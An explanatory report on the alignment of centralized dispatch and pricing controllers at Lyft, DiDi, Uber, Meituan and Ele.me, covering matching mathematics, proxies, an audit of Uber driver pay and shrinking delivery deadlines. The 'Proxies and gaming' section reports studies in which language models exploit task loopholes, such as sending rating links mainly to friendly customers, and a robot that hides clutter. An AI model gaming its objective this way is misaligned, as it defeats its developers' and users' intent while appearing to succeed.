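# Alignment of centralized controllers that direct fleets of machines and workers

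## How one program directs many machines and people

A centralized controller is software that assigns tasks, routes, prices or output levels to many machines or people from one place. A ride-hailing company uses one to send drivers to passengers, a warehouse uses one to move robots between shelves, and an electricity grid uses one to set how much each power plant generates. The operator is the company or public body that owns the controller and sets its goals. Dispatch means giving a particular job to a particular driver, robot or plant. Alignment here means that the controller pursues what people want from it, so whether it is aligned depends a good deal on which people one asks.

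The use of software to direct workers is called algorithmic management. The OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) defines it as the use of software, with or without AI, to automate some or all of the tasks that human managers traditionally did. In practice, these tasks are assigning, monitoring, evaluating, paying and disciplining workers. Digital labour platforms adopted it first, but it has spread well beyond them. The European Parliament's resolution *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) reports that computer systems allocate tasks to 27.4 percent of workers in the EU, and programs monitor the performance of 26.5 percent. Estimates of the share of EU companies with at least one such tool range from a quarter to 80 percent, so the surveys almost certainly don't all use the same definition.

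Managers have mixed feelings about algorithmic management software. The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* draws on a survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries. According to the European Parliament, 60 percent of these managers thought the software improved their own decisions, but 28 percent worried about unclear accountability when a decision turned out wrong, and 27 percent could not follow the software's logic.

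### The loop

These controllers all run roughly the same loop, in which they observe, forecast, optimize, issue instructions, measure the results and update. Engineers at the Chinese ride-hailing company DiDi describe their version in unusual detail in *GenMatch* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

| Step | What happens at DiDi | Who sets it |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | At fixed intervals the program collects open orders and free drivers, and drops pairs that break rules on pickup distance or service area | The operator writes the rules |
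| Forecast | Models predict whether a driver will accept an order and whether either side will then cancel | Engineers choose what to predict; past trips determine the numbers |
| Optimize | A hand-written value function turns the predictions into one score per pair, and a matching algorithm finds the best set of pairs | The operator, through the value function |
| Instruct | The program sends each chosen order to its driver | The operator; the driver may still decline |
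| Measure | The program logs acceptances, cancellations and completed trips | The operator picks what to log |
| Update | Engineers retrain the models on the logs | The operator picks the data and the test that a new version must pass |

The observe step produces the state estimate, the controller's internal picture of where everything is and what it is doing. Errors in this estimate carry into every later step. The update step can also run faster than retraining. For example, *Reinforcement Learning in the Wild* (2022) describes a ride-hailing dispatcher with a feedback mechanism that monitors market-wide performance and keeps the rate of failed assignments low.

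Drivers and passengers provide input to this loop whenever they accept or cancel a ride, but they don't set its terms. Neither do robots in a centrally controlled fleet. *Review of Autonomous Mobile Robots for the Warehouse Environment* (Keith and La, 2024) describes a commercial fleet program that coordinates up to 100 robots. A user sets the priorities, and the program then assigns work based on each robot's position and availability.

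DiDi's newer system replaces the forecasts, the value function and the matching algorithm with a single model that learns from completed trips. In live tests in three cities, it raised the share of orders that ended in a completed trip by 3.86 percent. DiDi keeps most of its control over the goal, even though nobody writes a value function by hand any more. It chose to have the model learn from completed trips, and it chose the four headline measures: answered orders, completed orders, pickup time and the total value of rides sold. It also tracked driver income, which rose 2.99 percent, but did not make it a headline measure.

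### Two drivers and two riders

The optimize step is usually some version of the assignment problem, a standard problem in mathematics. Let $c_{ij}$ be the cost of sending driver $i$ to job $j$, and let $x_{ij}$ be 1 if the program makes that match and 0 if it doesn't. The task is then

$$\min_x \sum_{i,j} c_{ij}\,x_{ij} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i x_{ij} = 1 \ \text{for every job } j, \quad \sum_j x_{ij} \le 1 \ \text{for every driver } i.$$

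The sum on the left is the objective, which the controller is built to minimize (or to maximize, if the signs are reversed). The conditions on the right are constraints, which the controller may not violate even to improve the objective. They require that every job gets one driver and that no driver gets two jobs.

*A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the American ride-hailing company Lyft, gives a small example of matching drivers to riders. Driver A is 3 minutes from Rider 1 and 10 minutes from Rider 2. Driver B is 2 minutes from Rider 1 and 5 minutes from Rider 2. Rider 1 asks first, so a program that gives each rider in turn the nearest free driver sends B to Rider 1. That leaves A for Rider 2, for a total wait of 2 + 10 = 12 minutes. A program that matches both riders together sends A to Rider 1 and B to Rider 2, for a total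 of 3 + 5 = 8 minutes. Rider 1 waits one minute longer, and Rider 2 waits five minutes less.

This is why Lyft gathers requests for a few seconds and solves them as a batch. Ten drivers and ten riders can be paired in more than 3.6 million ways, but the Hungarian method, which the mathematician Harold Kuhn published in 1955, finds the best one without checking them all. The toy example exaggerates the benefit, though. When Liu and colleagues replaced DiDi's joint solver with a greedy one in simulations of three cities, the completion rate fell by 1.3 to 2.4 percent, and average pickups became slightly quicker.

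Matching by pickup time also leaves out where a trip ends. Lyft's controller therefore learns a value $V(s)$, the money a driver at a given place and hour can expect to earn over the next several hours. It scores a match by the fare plus the value of the destination minus the value of the place the driver leaves. Suppose Driver A logs off and both riders would pay the same fare. Based on pickup time alone, the controller would send Driver B to Rider 1. Using the learned values, it can send B to Rider 2 instead if Rider 2 is going somewhere busy and Rider 1 is going somewhere quiet.

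The controller revises these values after every match:

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,\big(r + \gamma^{d}\,V(s') - V(s)\big)$$

Here $r$ is the fare, $s'$ is the destination, $d$ is the trip's length, $\gamma$ is the discount on later earnings, and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. If a trip turns out better than the old estimate implied, the estimate for its starting point rises. In Azagirre and colleagues' experiments across Lyft's markets, the method led to 13 percent fewer requests for which Lyft could find no driver.

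### Leaving a harm out, pricing it, forbidding it

Suppose Driver B is near the end of a very long shift, Rider 2 wants an hour's drive out of town, and Rider 1 is only going round the corner. The program still chooses the 8-minute answer, which gives Driver B the long trip, because its objective doesn't include fatigue.

The operator can account for the harm by adding a penalty, in minutes, whenever a tired driver gets a long trip, or it can forbid such matches.

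| Treatment of fatigue | A to Rider 1, B to Rider 2 | B to Rider 1, A to Rider 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 8 | 12 | Tired driver takes the long trip |
| Charge of 3 minutes | 11 | 12 | Tired driver takes the long trip |
| Charge of 5 minutes | 13 | 12 | Rested driver takes the long trip |
| Forbidden | not allowed | 12 | Rested driver takes the long trip |

The last two rows lead to the same pairing here, but they can differ when circumstances change. If Driver A were 40 minutes from Rider 2 instead of 10, the right-hand pairing would total 42 minutes, while the left-hand one would still total 13 with the 5-minute charge, so the charge would no longer keep the tired driver off the road. The ban would, but Rider 2 would wait 40 minutes. Constraints can therefore lengthen waits, and sometimes no pairing satisfies them. If the operator in the original example caps every wait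 at four minutes, neither driver can reach Rider 2 in time, and somebody has to decide whether to relax the cap or leave Rider 2 without a car.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue for using constraints where a requirement is non-negotiable. They write about training neural networks, but most of their argument also applies to directing fleets. For some problems, no charge gives the right answer. For example, suppose the task is to minimize $\cos x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$ while keeping $\sin x$ within a limit $\epsilon$. The correct answer is $x = \arcsin \epsilon$. If a charge replaces the limit, the task becomes minimizing $\cos x + c \sin x$. The answer is then $\pi/2$ for $c$ below 1, which ignores the limit, and 0 for $c$ above 1, which gives up the whole gain. Dispatch can jump in a similar way. In the table, the assignment stays the same until the charge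 passes four minutes, and then all of it flips.

Their other point, about accountability, matters more for controllers that direct people. An outsider can check whether "No tired driver takes a trip over 30 minutes" is true, but a fatigue penalty of 5 can't be true or false. An engineer who lowers the penalty to 3 relaxes the rule, but this can pass for routine tuning, whereas rewriting the 30-minute limit visibly changes the rule.

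### Proxies and gaming

Short pickups are a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people really want, which is good service. Completed trips are likewise a proxy for satisfied customers. The standard warning about proxies is Goodhart's law, which *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) quotes as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

How badly a measure fails once it becomes a target depends on its errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) writes the measure as $M = G + \xi$, the true goal $G$ plus a discrepancy $\xi$. If the discrepancies follow a normal bell curve, Goodhart's law is very weak. If they follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, enormous errors are more common than enormous successes. Among the top scores, $G$ then falls as $M$ rises, so pushing $M$ higher damages $G$.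 This model is very basic. Majka and El-Mhamdi dropped its usual assumption that goal and error are independent, and found that this changes nothing essential when both have thin tails. With a thick-tailed error, they again found a case where over-optimizing backfires. In dispatch, for example, if a phone's frozen position makes a driver look thirty seconds away, a program that searches thousands of driver-job pairs for the shortest arrival time will pick that driver.

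A pilot project may not reveal that the proxy diverges from the goal. *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains that a proxy may show no sign of breaking down under weak optimization and diverge from the goal only under stronger optimization.

In specification gaming, the system itself scores well on the stated objective while defeating its purpose. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, count an action as gaming if developers or users did not intend it and it scores highly anyway. They gave language models eight tasks with loopholes, and every model used the loopholes at least some of the time in most of the tasks. In a customer-service task, models gamed the objective by sending the rating link more often to friendly customers than to angry ones. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, describe a cleaning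 robot whose objective is to minimize visible clutter, and which could therefore hide things under tables. They distinguish this from a system breaking a limit its developers believed was firm.

Simple arithmetic can lead a dispatch program to leave a rider without a driver. If the program is scored on the average wait of the riders it picks up, and no longer has to assign a driver to every job, the best answer in Lyft's example becomes sending driver B to Rider 1 and nobody to Rider 2, for an average wait of two minutes.

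In participant gaming, by contrast, workers or firms exploit the controller's rules for their own gain. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) uses "adversarial" for the variety of Goodhart's law in which other parties game the chosen proxy. Suppose Driver B prefers the short trip and fakes a position on the far side of Rider 1, still 2 minutes from Rider 1 but 10 from Rider 2. The totals become 13 and 12, and B gets the short trip. The solver calculated correctly from false data, so a better solver would not help.

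### Three kinds of trouble

A controller can fail its operator, serve its operator at other people's expense, or break down in conditions it was not built for.

*Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) distinguishes between failing the operator and harming others. A system has direct alignment when it pursues its operator's goals, and social alignment when it pursues goals consistent with those of society, including everyone it affects. In the paper's example of a direct failure, a developer who wants unbiased hiring software removes race from the data, but the software infers race from names and addresses. In its example of a social failure, a developer's recommendation model maximizes engagement as planned, and the developer continues to use it after learning that it polarizes users.

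Whether the program failed when it sent Driver B, who was tired, on a long trip depends on what the operator wanted. If the operator wanted tired drivers kept off long trips, the program failed, and the operator has good reason to fix it. If the operator never cared whether drivers were tired, the program worked as designed. Better engineering won't fix the operator's indifference, so Korinek and Balwit look to laws, norms and other outside pressure.

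Some evidence suggests that algorithmic management harms workers. *Algorithmic management and psychosocial risks at work*, an editorial by Bowdler, Lahti and colleagues (2026), cites an analysis of survey data on 27,250 workers in the EU. Each one-unit rise in the intensity of algorithmic management was associated with a 21 percent rise in psychosocial risks, which include time pressure and isolation. This correlation does not establish cause, and the field has no standard way to measure the intensity of algorithmic management. The editorial also stresses that the effects depend on how and why employers use the software.

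A controller can also break down when its objective is sound and nobody is gaming it. Lyft faced a version of this in early 2020, when the pandemic cut demand sharply. Drivers stayed on for some weeks and then left, and demand and driver supply recovered at different speeds in different places. Lyft concluded that its algorithms had to cope better with shocks, which was one reason for learning driver values in real time. Another protection is a simpler fallback. DiDi's new dispatch engine hands over to the older one when it times out or produces malformed output. This protects against crashes, but not against well-formed output that is wrong.

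### Narrow actions, wide reach

These controllers are very limited by the standards of current AI. Lyft's can match, delay or reject a request, but it cannot hire anyone or redesign the app. Its learning component learns only how much a location is worth at a given hour. The controller cannot change the objective its operator set, for example by ranking sleep above earnings.

A centralized controller applies one decision rule to everybody it directs. Lyft's matching system, for example, handles hundreds of millions of matches a year. A human dispatcher who keeps giving long trips to tired drivers does harm at one depot, but a controller that uses a rule with no term for fatigue does the same harm in every city at once, with a new batch of assignments every few seconds.

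Such a rule is also hard to test on a few people first. If Lyft had given half its users the new algorithm, both halves would still have shared the same drivers, so comparing them would have meant little. Azagirre and colleagues instead switched the algorithm on and off for whole regions over a month. After each switch to the new method, most measures of the market took two to three hours to settle.

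## Uber: pay and trips set by an algorithm drivers cannot see

Uber's controller matches drivers with riders, as Lyft's does. It also sets the rider's fare and the driver's pay for each trip. Drivers in the UK have been fighting the company for several years over how it calculates their pay.

### From a fixed cut to a price for every trip

In Uber's early years in the UK, a trip's distance and duration determined the fare. Uber kept 20 percent (later 25), and the driver got the rest. Under example rates Uber published in 2022, the fare was £2.40 to start, plus £1.20 a mile and 12p a minute. A five-mile trip lasting twenty minutes would cost the rider £10.80, of which the driver would get £8.10 and Uber £2.70. Surge pricing, which raises fares when too few drivers are free, raised the driver's pay too, so drivers had little reason to mind when Uber charged riders more.

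In March 2022, after a High Court ruling required private-hire companies to contract with riders directly, Uber removed the rider's fare and its own fee from drivers' receipts but kept the rates the same. It launched dynamic pricing in London in February 2023 and extended it to the rest of the UK by that summer. According to *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025), the software now sets the fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip, based on the pickup and drop-off points, the time, the odds that the rider or driver will cancel, and other factors that Uber hasn't disclosed.

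Drivers see their pay and the destination before they accept a trip. They don't see the fare, and Uber bars them from asking the passenger what it was. Since the end of 2024 the app has shown Uber's average share each week, but not its share of individual trips. When Uber launched dynamic pricing in London, it said that its average share would stay the same and that more reliable service would bring drivers more trips, according to Computer Weekly's *Uber introduces dynamic pricing algorithm in London*. A single driver can't check either claim, though both are checkable in principle.

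### An audit built from drivers' own records

Under UK and EU data protection law, people can demand a copy of the personal data a company holds on them. Binns and colleagues, computer scientists at Oxford, used this right to audit Uber. They worked for two years with Worker Info Exchange, a campaign group run by former Uber driver James Farrar. The group requested the data on behalf of 258 UK drivers, and the records cover more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024.

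Each request returned 40 to 45 files, with no ID number linking a payment to a trip. The researchers matched the two by their timestamps and compared what the rider paid with what the driver received. The matching is laborious, but the data come from Uber's own systems and follow the same driver for years. Open data rarely tracks individual drivers. Chicago publishes a record of every ride-hailing trip in the city but removes the drivers' identities. Dang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Disparities in Rideshare Drivers' Earning and Work Patterns*, therefore had to combine nearby trips into working days for imaginary drivers and use the rider's payment as a proxy for the driver's earnings. They found that inflation-adjusted earnings declined after a peak in 2021, but this kind of data can't show how a company and its drivers split a fare.

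Legal access also has weaknesses. Uber decides the format of the files, and from February 2022 until dynamic pricing began, the field that had held the rider's fare held something else, so the audit has no figures for Uber's share in that year. Companies also resist requests for data. According to Computer Weekly, an Amsterdam court had to order Uber in March 2021 to release more of the data behind its decisions about drivers. The court also rejected Uber's claim that drivers who request data collectively are abusing an individual right.

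The audit's pay figures depend heavily on which hours count as work. Uber counts the time from when a driver accepts a trip until they drop off the passenger. A UK employment tribunal, whose view the Supreme Court upheld in 2021, also counted the time a driver spends logged in and ready for a trip. From 2020 to 2024, the drivers averaged £29.46 an hour by Uber's definition and £15.98 by the tribunal's, before fuel, insurance and other costs.

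| Measure | Before dynamic pricing | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pay per hour logged in (adjusted for inflation) | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Pay per hour on a job (adjusted for inflation) | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| Uber's share of the fare, mean | 25% | 25% |
| Uber's share of the fare, median | 25% | 29% |
| What Uber kept per hour a driver spent on trips | £8.47 | £11.70 |

The pay rows compare the year before the change with the year after. The last row compares January 2020–February 2022 with March 2023–October 2024.

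Uber's claim about its average share holds up if every trip counts equally. But the share now varies widely. On some trips Uber kept more than half the fare, and on others it paid the driver more than the rider had paid. Its share also tended to be larger on expensive trips, so it kept a larger part of total fares than that average suggests. Suppose Uber keeps 10 percent of a £6 fare and 40 percent of a £30 fare. Its average share over the two trips is 25 percent, but it has kept £12.60 out of £36, which is 35 percent. This is how Uber could keep 38 percent more per hour of driving while its average share stayed the same. The 38 percent probably overstates the effect of the pricing change, though, because the earlier period includes the pandemic and Binns and colleagues don't mention correcting these two figures for inflation.

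Uber's new terms for drivers outside London, which took effect in 2026, explicitly allow a variable service fee of 3 to 49 percent, according to TaxiPoint's *DEVASTATING IMPACT*. Uber said in City AM's *Uber drivers plot exodus as platform swerves 'taxi tax'* that the terms don't change the portion of fares it keeps, and that it drops its fee on some trips to attract passengers in bad weather or at quiet times.

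### Who lost, and whether the software singles drivers out

For 114 of the drivers, the audit had data covering a full year both before and after the change. Their average pay per hour logged in fell from £18.52 to £17.07, with 93 ending up worse off and 21 better off. The paper's charts show the two groups' pay diverging after February 2023, though some divergence is guaranteed because Binns and colleagues grouped the drivers by whether their pay had risen or fallen. The more informative findings are that most of the drivers lost pay and that neither hours worked nor years of experience explained which ones did.

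Many drivers suspect that the software learns how little each of them will accept. Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, made this easier to believe when he told investors that the company could get better at "targeting of different trips to different drivers", based partly on their behaviour. Uber denies setting pay this way, and said in the Irish Examiner's *Uber drivers launch European class action over 'soulless' and 'scary' AI algorithm* (2026) that a driver's history of accepting or rejecting trips does not affect the pay it offers. The audit contains one piece of weak evidence, which if anything supports Uber. Drivers whose pay held up had accepted slightly more of the trips they were offered, but if the software paid less to drivers who accepted more readily, their pay should have fallen. However, they may have accepted more trips because they were getting better offers.

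A court may get further with the collective claim that Worker Info Exchange's international arm filed in Amsterdam in September 2026, which relates to about 241,000 drivers. TaxiPoint's *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay* (2026) reports that Oxera, a consultancy the claimants commissioned, estimated that affected UK drivers had lost an average of £5,300 a year since 2021, or £3.44 an hour in real terms. The hourly figure is close to the £3.14 fall in the audit, but Oxera's estimate starts two years before dynamic pricing reached London, so the two don't measure the same change.

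The audit's weakest finding is about how predictable pay is. Binns and colleagues trained models on one year's trips, with more than 60 variables per trip, to predict pay in a later year. They scored the models by $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect prediction, 0 for always guessing the average, and negative for anything worse than that. A model trained on 2021 trips scored 0.84 on 2022 trips, but one trained on 2022 trips scored −54 on 2023 trips. Binns and colleagues conclude that what drivers had learned about which trips pay well may no longer help them.

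Other scores in the same table don't fit this explanation very well. A model trained on trips from 2017 scored 0.79 on 2023, and one trained on 2019 scored 0.83 on 2024. If dynamic pricing had replaced the old patterns, these models should have failed too. A change in Uber's data fields, like the one that hid the fares in 2022, might explain part of the collapse. A model trained on 2023 scored 0.89 on 2024, so a model could learn the new prices, at least with the pooled records of many drivers.

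Binns and colleagues acknowledge the study's larger limits. Their sample is 258 of about 100,000 drivers in the UK, and people who volunteer their data to a campaign group are more likely than most to have a grievance. A before-and-after comparison also can't separate the effect of dynamic pricing from changes in demand, traffic or the number of drivers. Uber said it did "not recognise the figures" and that some of the claims were "totally false", according to the BBC's *Uber fares up despite driver income decline*. It repeated that its share, averaged over the week, had been stable for several years. But the GMB, the union that Uber consulted before the London launch, said its members had also reported declining earnings, according to Richardson's *GMB Union backs call for action on Uber's dynamic pricing model*.

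### Waiting as a free input

Drivers lose income while they wait for trips, and Uber mostly doesn't. To see how this affects the objective, suppose riders in a district take 20 trips in an hour. Each trip pays the driver £10 and takes half an hour, including the pickup. That makes 10 hours of paid work, however many drivers are logged in.

| Drivers logged in | Hours on a job | Hours waiting | Total pay | Pay per hour on a job | Pay per hour logged in |
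|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 10 | 2 | £200 | £20 | £16.67 |
| 20 | 10 | 10 | £200 | £20 | £10.00 |

Uber pays the same total in both rows, but riders are better off in the second because the nearest free driver is closer. *Price Cycles in Ridesharing Platforms* (Yu, Ma and Wierman, 2022) uses a simple model in which pickup time is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of waiting drivers, so five times as many waiting drivers would cut it by about 55 percent. Each driver earns £6.67 an hour less in the second row. Uber's guarantee of the national living wage doesn't make up the difference, because under its 2022 terms it covers only the time from accepting a trip to dropping off the rider, and every driver still makes £20 an hour for that time.

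Yu and colleagues also write down what a dispatcher would maximize if it cared about everybody's time. Slightly simplified, the welfare it produces per hour is

$$w = m\,\big(v - (c_r + c_d)\,\eta(n)\big) - c_d\,n$$

Here $m$ is the number of trips per hour, and $v$ is what an average trip is worth to the rider after the driver's costs of making it. There are $n$ drivers waiting, $\eta(n)$ is the pickup time, and $c_r$ and $c_d$ are the costs of an hour of a rider's and a driver's time. The last term, $c_d\,n$, is the cost of keeping drivers waiting. It limits how many waiting drivers are worth having, because without it every extra one would increase $w$. Yu and colleagues assume that competition pushes the big platforms towards maximizing something like $w$. But a company that pays only for trips bears the cost of waiting only indirectly, if drivers get fed up and leave faster than it can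 recruit new ones.

In the audit's data, longer waits between jobs seem to have reduced the drivers' hourly earnings more than lower pay for each job did. Between the year before dynamic pricing and the year after, pay per hour logged in fell by 14 percent, while pay per hour on a job fell by only 3 percent, so about four-fifths of the loss came from longer waits. Dividing pay per hour logged in by pay per hour on a job gives a rough estimate of the share of time drivers spent on jobs, which fell from about 60 percent to 53 percent. In most months since 2023, the drivers spent more time waiting for their next job than with passengers.

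The longer waits complicate the case against dynamic pricing because they may have another cause. Drivers told Binns and colleagues that a recruitment drive had put some 10,000 new drivers on the road, which could have lengthened waits even if Uber had never changed its pricing. That does little to excuse Uber, which decides how many drivers to sign up. But a campaign that restored the fixed 25 percent fee and left waiting time unpaid might recover only a small part of what drivers lost.

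### Logging off to raise the price

The best-known way drivers push back is to fake a shortage. Surge pricing depends on the controller's state estimate, which includes the number of drivers online. If all the drivers in an area switch off their apps, the software registers a shortage and raises the price, and the drivers can then switch back on and take trips at the higher rate. A 2019 television report that Yu and colleagues quote found drivers at Reagan National Airport, outside Washington, doing this several times a night for a minute or two at a time.

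*Anomalous supply shortages from dynamic pricing in on-demand mobility* (Schröder, Storch and colleagues, 2020) explains the incentive with a game between two drivers. Suppose there are 1.5 riders to serve on average, the base fare is $10, and the surge fee rises to an additional $10 when neither driver is online. In the model, a driver's expected earnings in dollars are:

| | Other driver stays online | Other driver logs off |
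|---|---|---|
| Stay online | 7.50 | 13.33 |
| Log off briefly | 6.67 | 15.00 |

If both stay online, they share 1.5 riders at the base fare. If both log off, the price doubles before they return. But a driver who logs off alone loses money, because the other takes the one customer who is certain to appear, at a higher price. Each driver therefore needs some trust that the other will log off too, which is presumably why drivers organize it in airport parking lots and online forums. With 1.8 riders instead of 1.5, a driver would earn more by logging off whatever the other did.

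It is unclear how often mass log-offs happen. Sophos News (2017) reported on researchers who interviewed drivers in New York and London and read a drivers' forum, where one poster claimed they happened every week. Uber said the behaviour was neither widespread nor allowed. Schröder and colleagues looked for signs of it in some 28 million price estimates, which they collected over about four weeks in 2019 for 137 Uber routes in 59 urban areas. At Reagan airport, the evening price spikes showed no relation to the number of seats on arriving planes, so demand probably didn't cause them. Similar spikes appeared in several other cities, including Warsaw, Montreal, Chicago and New York. Schröder and colleagues acknowledge that price data alone can't prove that drivers caused the spikes. All of this evidence predates the system Uber introduced in the UK in 2023.

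The tactic also probably doesn't make drivers richer. The game with two drivers ends once they have taken their trips at the high price. Yu and colleagues model the whole cycle, in which all the drivers come back online at once, the surplus of drivers pushes the price down, and they eventually log off again. They prove that such a cycle can sustain itself, because no driver gains by acting differently from the rest. But in markets dense enough with drivers and riders, drivers as a group earn less and wait longer than they would at a steady price. A few trips pay very well, but many others pay badly. Riders may even be better off on average, although they can't get a car while all the drivers are offline.

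Uber responded at Reagan airport by capping the surge fee. Schröder and colleagues argue that caps don't work well, and could encourage log-offs if riders are very sensitive to price. Yu and colleagues recommend a price floor instead, since drivers have less reason to log off if the price can't fall very far. As a rule of thumb, they would set the floor at the price where demand is double its level in the ideal steady state.

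Some of the ways drivers game the app do not hurt the company. Lindsey Cameron, a Wharton professor who has studied ride-hailing drivers, told Knowledge at Wharton that switching the app on and off, or declining several rides in a row, gives drivers a small but real sense of choice. That feeling helps keep them working, which is one of the company's main goals.

### What automatic matching does to drivers

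In *Unintended Consequences of Algorithmic Management*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) studied drivers on a major South Korean ride-hailing platform who joined and later left a franchise scheme that matches them with riders automatically and doesn't let them refuse trips. They compared how these drivers' behaviour changed with how other drivers' behaviour changed over the same period (a difference-in-differences design).

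Under automatic matching, drivers became worse at adjusting their movements to sudden changes in demand. They also spent less time cruising for passengers, spread out more across the city, and earned more. All of these changes persisted after they left the scheme.

The first finding looks like a loss of skill. Drivers who no longer have to work out where the next passenger will be may stop practising, and the persistence of the effect suggests that convenience alone doesn't explain it. But their higher income persisted too, so whatever they forgot doesn't seem to have cost them much. Perhaps they had learned more valuable habits, such as not crowding into the same busy areas as everyone else. Loss of skill is a more reasonable worry for drivers as a group. If most of them stop judging the market for themselves, they have less to fall back on when the operator changes the terms.

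For drivers, the Korean study is some of the best evidence that central matching can help, because it follows people through the switch and finds that they spend less time driving without a passenger and earn more. For riders, the strongest evidence is probably still Lyft's regional experiment, in which better matching left fewer requests without an available driver. Yu and colleagues also cite 2016 research which found that ride-hailing drivers have a passenger in the car for a significantly larger share of their time than traditional taxi drivers do. That finding fits Uber less neatly now that its UK drivers often spend more time waiting than carrying passengers. Good matching reduces wasted time for a given number of drivers, but the operator can cancel the whole gain by adding more drivers.

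### A controller that serves its operator

The controller mostly serves Uber's interests. Uber keeps more per hour of driving than it used to, and it has a large pool of drivers available at almost no cost. Surge gaming corrupts the controller's data and leaves riders stranded, but it seems to be a fairly small failure. The trips on which Uber loses money may not be failures, because the company says it deliberately cuts its fee to attract passengers. In Korinek and Balwit's terms, the controller has direct alignment but lacks social alignment.

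Drivers bear most of the gap through unpaid waiting, and riders on expensive trips probably bear some of it through higher fares. Only Uber can see both sides of every trip as it happens. A driver can decline an offer, log off, or request the records and spend months decoding them, but none of this changes the objective, and neither would a better matching algorithm. If waiting is to count, a court has to make Uber pay for it by enforcing the tribunal's definition of working time, or a regulator has to limit the number of drivers on the road.

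It is still unclear how much of the drivers' loss dynamic pricing itself caused. The clearest evidence would come from a regional on-off test like Lyft's that compares drivers' earnings per hour logged in. Uber could run that test but has little reason to publish the result.

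## Meituan and Ele.me: delivery deadlines that kept getting shorter

Meituan and Ele.me, which now operates as Taobao Flash, are China's two largest food-delivery platforms. Their controllers pick a rider for each meal and set a delivery deadline. Uber's pricing can cost drivers money, but a deadline that is too short can also lead to injuries among riders and pedestrians. Critics suspect the deadlines shrank partly because the software learned from riders who were breaking traffic rules to meet them.

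Much of the evidence comes from *Delivery Riders, Trapped in the System*, an investigation that the Chinese magazine Renwu published in September 2020 and the collective Chuang translated into English. Renwu's reporters spent six months on it and talked to about 30 riders, whose names they changed.

### How an order gets a rider and a deadline

The controller chooses a rider by distance from the restaurant and the customer, current workload, past rejections, weather and traffic, according to *The association between workloads and health hazard among delivery riders in China*. By 2019 Meituan's program usually gave each rider a batch of three to five orders. Five orders mean ten stops, which a rider can make in $10!/2^5 = 113{,}400$ sequences if every pickup has to come before its drop-off.

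Meituan's engineers judged the program by efficiency, customer experience and cost, and in 2017 they reported an upgrade that let four riders do the work of five. Weng and Yu (2021), in *Labor-right Protecting Dispatch of Meal Delivery Platforms*, observe that the industry's dispatch rules mainly aimed to satisfy customers or to use fewer riders. Their algorithm minimizes riders' waiting time while guaranteeing a level of service, so a platform could include riders' time in its objective and still deliver meals promptly.

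Meituan explained its deadlines in September 2021. According to Caixin's *Meituan Offers Glimpse Into How Takeout Delivery Times Are Set* (2021), the program makes four estimates and uses the longest:

$$D = \max\,(D_{\text{model}},\ D_{\text{city}},\ D_{\text{segment}},\ D_{\text{distance}})$$

A machine-learning model produces the first estimate from the order's details and local supply and demand. Meituan calls the other three "protection times". One reflects the city's geography and traffic, one adds up the typical time for each step from cooking to the customer's door, and one depends mainly on distance. Taking the longest of the four guards against the model suddenly producing a deadline that is far too short. It is probably a weaker guard against gradual shortening, because the typical step times presumably also come from past trips and would fall along with the model's estimate if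 most riders sped.

In 2020, gig riders, who choose their own hours, lost half the fee for an order that was even a minute late. Full-time riders belonged to local stations, which generally had to keep late orders below 3 percent. A station that missed this target could lose part of its income, and the bottom tenth of stations in each region risked elimination every year, so station managers had reason to push riders.

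### What Renwu found

Jin Zhuangzhuang, who managed a Meituan station for three years, told Renwu that the longest time limit for a 3 km delivery was 60 minutes in 2016, 45 in 2017 and 38 in 2018. An Ele.me rider in Beijing had his limit for a 2 km delivery cut from 32 minutes to 30 in October 2019. Across the industry, the average delivery time fell by ten minutes between 2016 and 2019.

Riders broke traffic laws to meet the shorter deadlines. One in a Shanghai suburb said he rode against traffic on almost every order, which saved him about five minutes each time. Another estimated that he could deliver only half as many orders if he obeyed every traffic law.

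Some deadlines were based on illegal routes because the controller's state estimate was wrong about where a scooter may ride. A rider in Guizhou showed Renwu a screenshot in which Meituan's navigation sent him against the traffic for nearly two kilometres. A video blogger who worked as a rider for a few days found that the app gave her walking directions, which ignore the direction of traffic, and calculated her time from the shortest route.

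Meituan's program stopped sending orders to a rider who already had twelve, but in heavy rain a station manager could still assign more by hand, and a rider at Jin's station might end up with as many as 26. A rider in Hunan who worked through a storm until two in the morning was paid less than usual that month because so many of his orders had been late.

### A loop that runs through the riders

The suspected loop begins when a model learns from past trips how long a delivery takes, and the controller turns that estimate into a deadline. Riders break traffic rules to be sure of meeting it, and their trips enter the log as ordinary fast trips. The next model learns from that log, so the controller sets a shorter deadline.

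In an example with invented numbers, a delivery takes 38 minutes if the rider obeys the law. Riders aim to arrive five minutes early, because a slow restaurant or a crowded lift could make them late. The program sets each new deadline at the average recorded time plus two minutes.

| Round | Deadline | Time riders take | Minutes saved by breaking rules | Next deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 35 | 3 | 37 |
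| 2 | 37 | 32 | 6 | 34 |
| 3 | 34 | 29 | 9 | 31 |

A rider who obeys every rule arrives two minutes early in the first round, one minute late in the second, and seven minutes late under the deadline set after the third.

If riders aim to be $m$ minutes early and the program adds $b$ minutes to the average, then as long as riders have to break rules to keep their margin,

$$D_{t+1} = D_t - m + b$$

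The deadline shrinks only if $m$ is larger than $b$. With five minutes added instead of two, the deadline would stay at 40 minutes. The operator chooses $b$, so management partly decides the deadline even when a model learns it without anyone's instructions.

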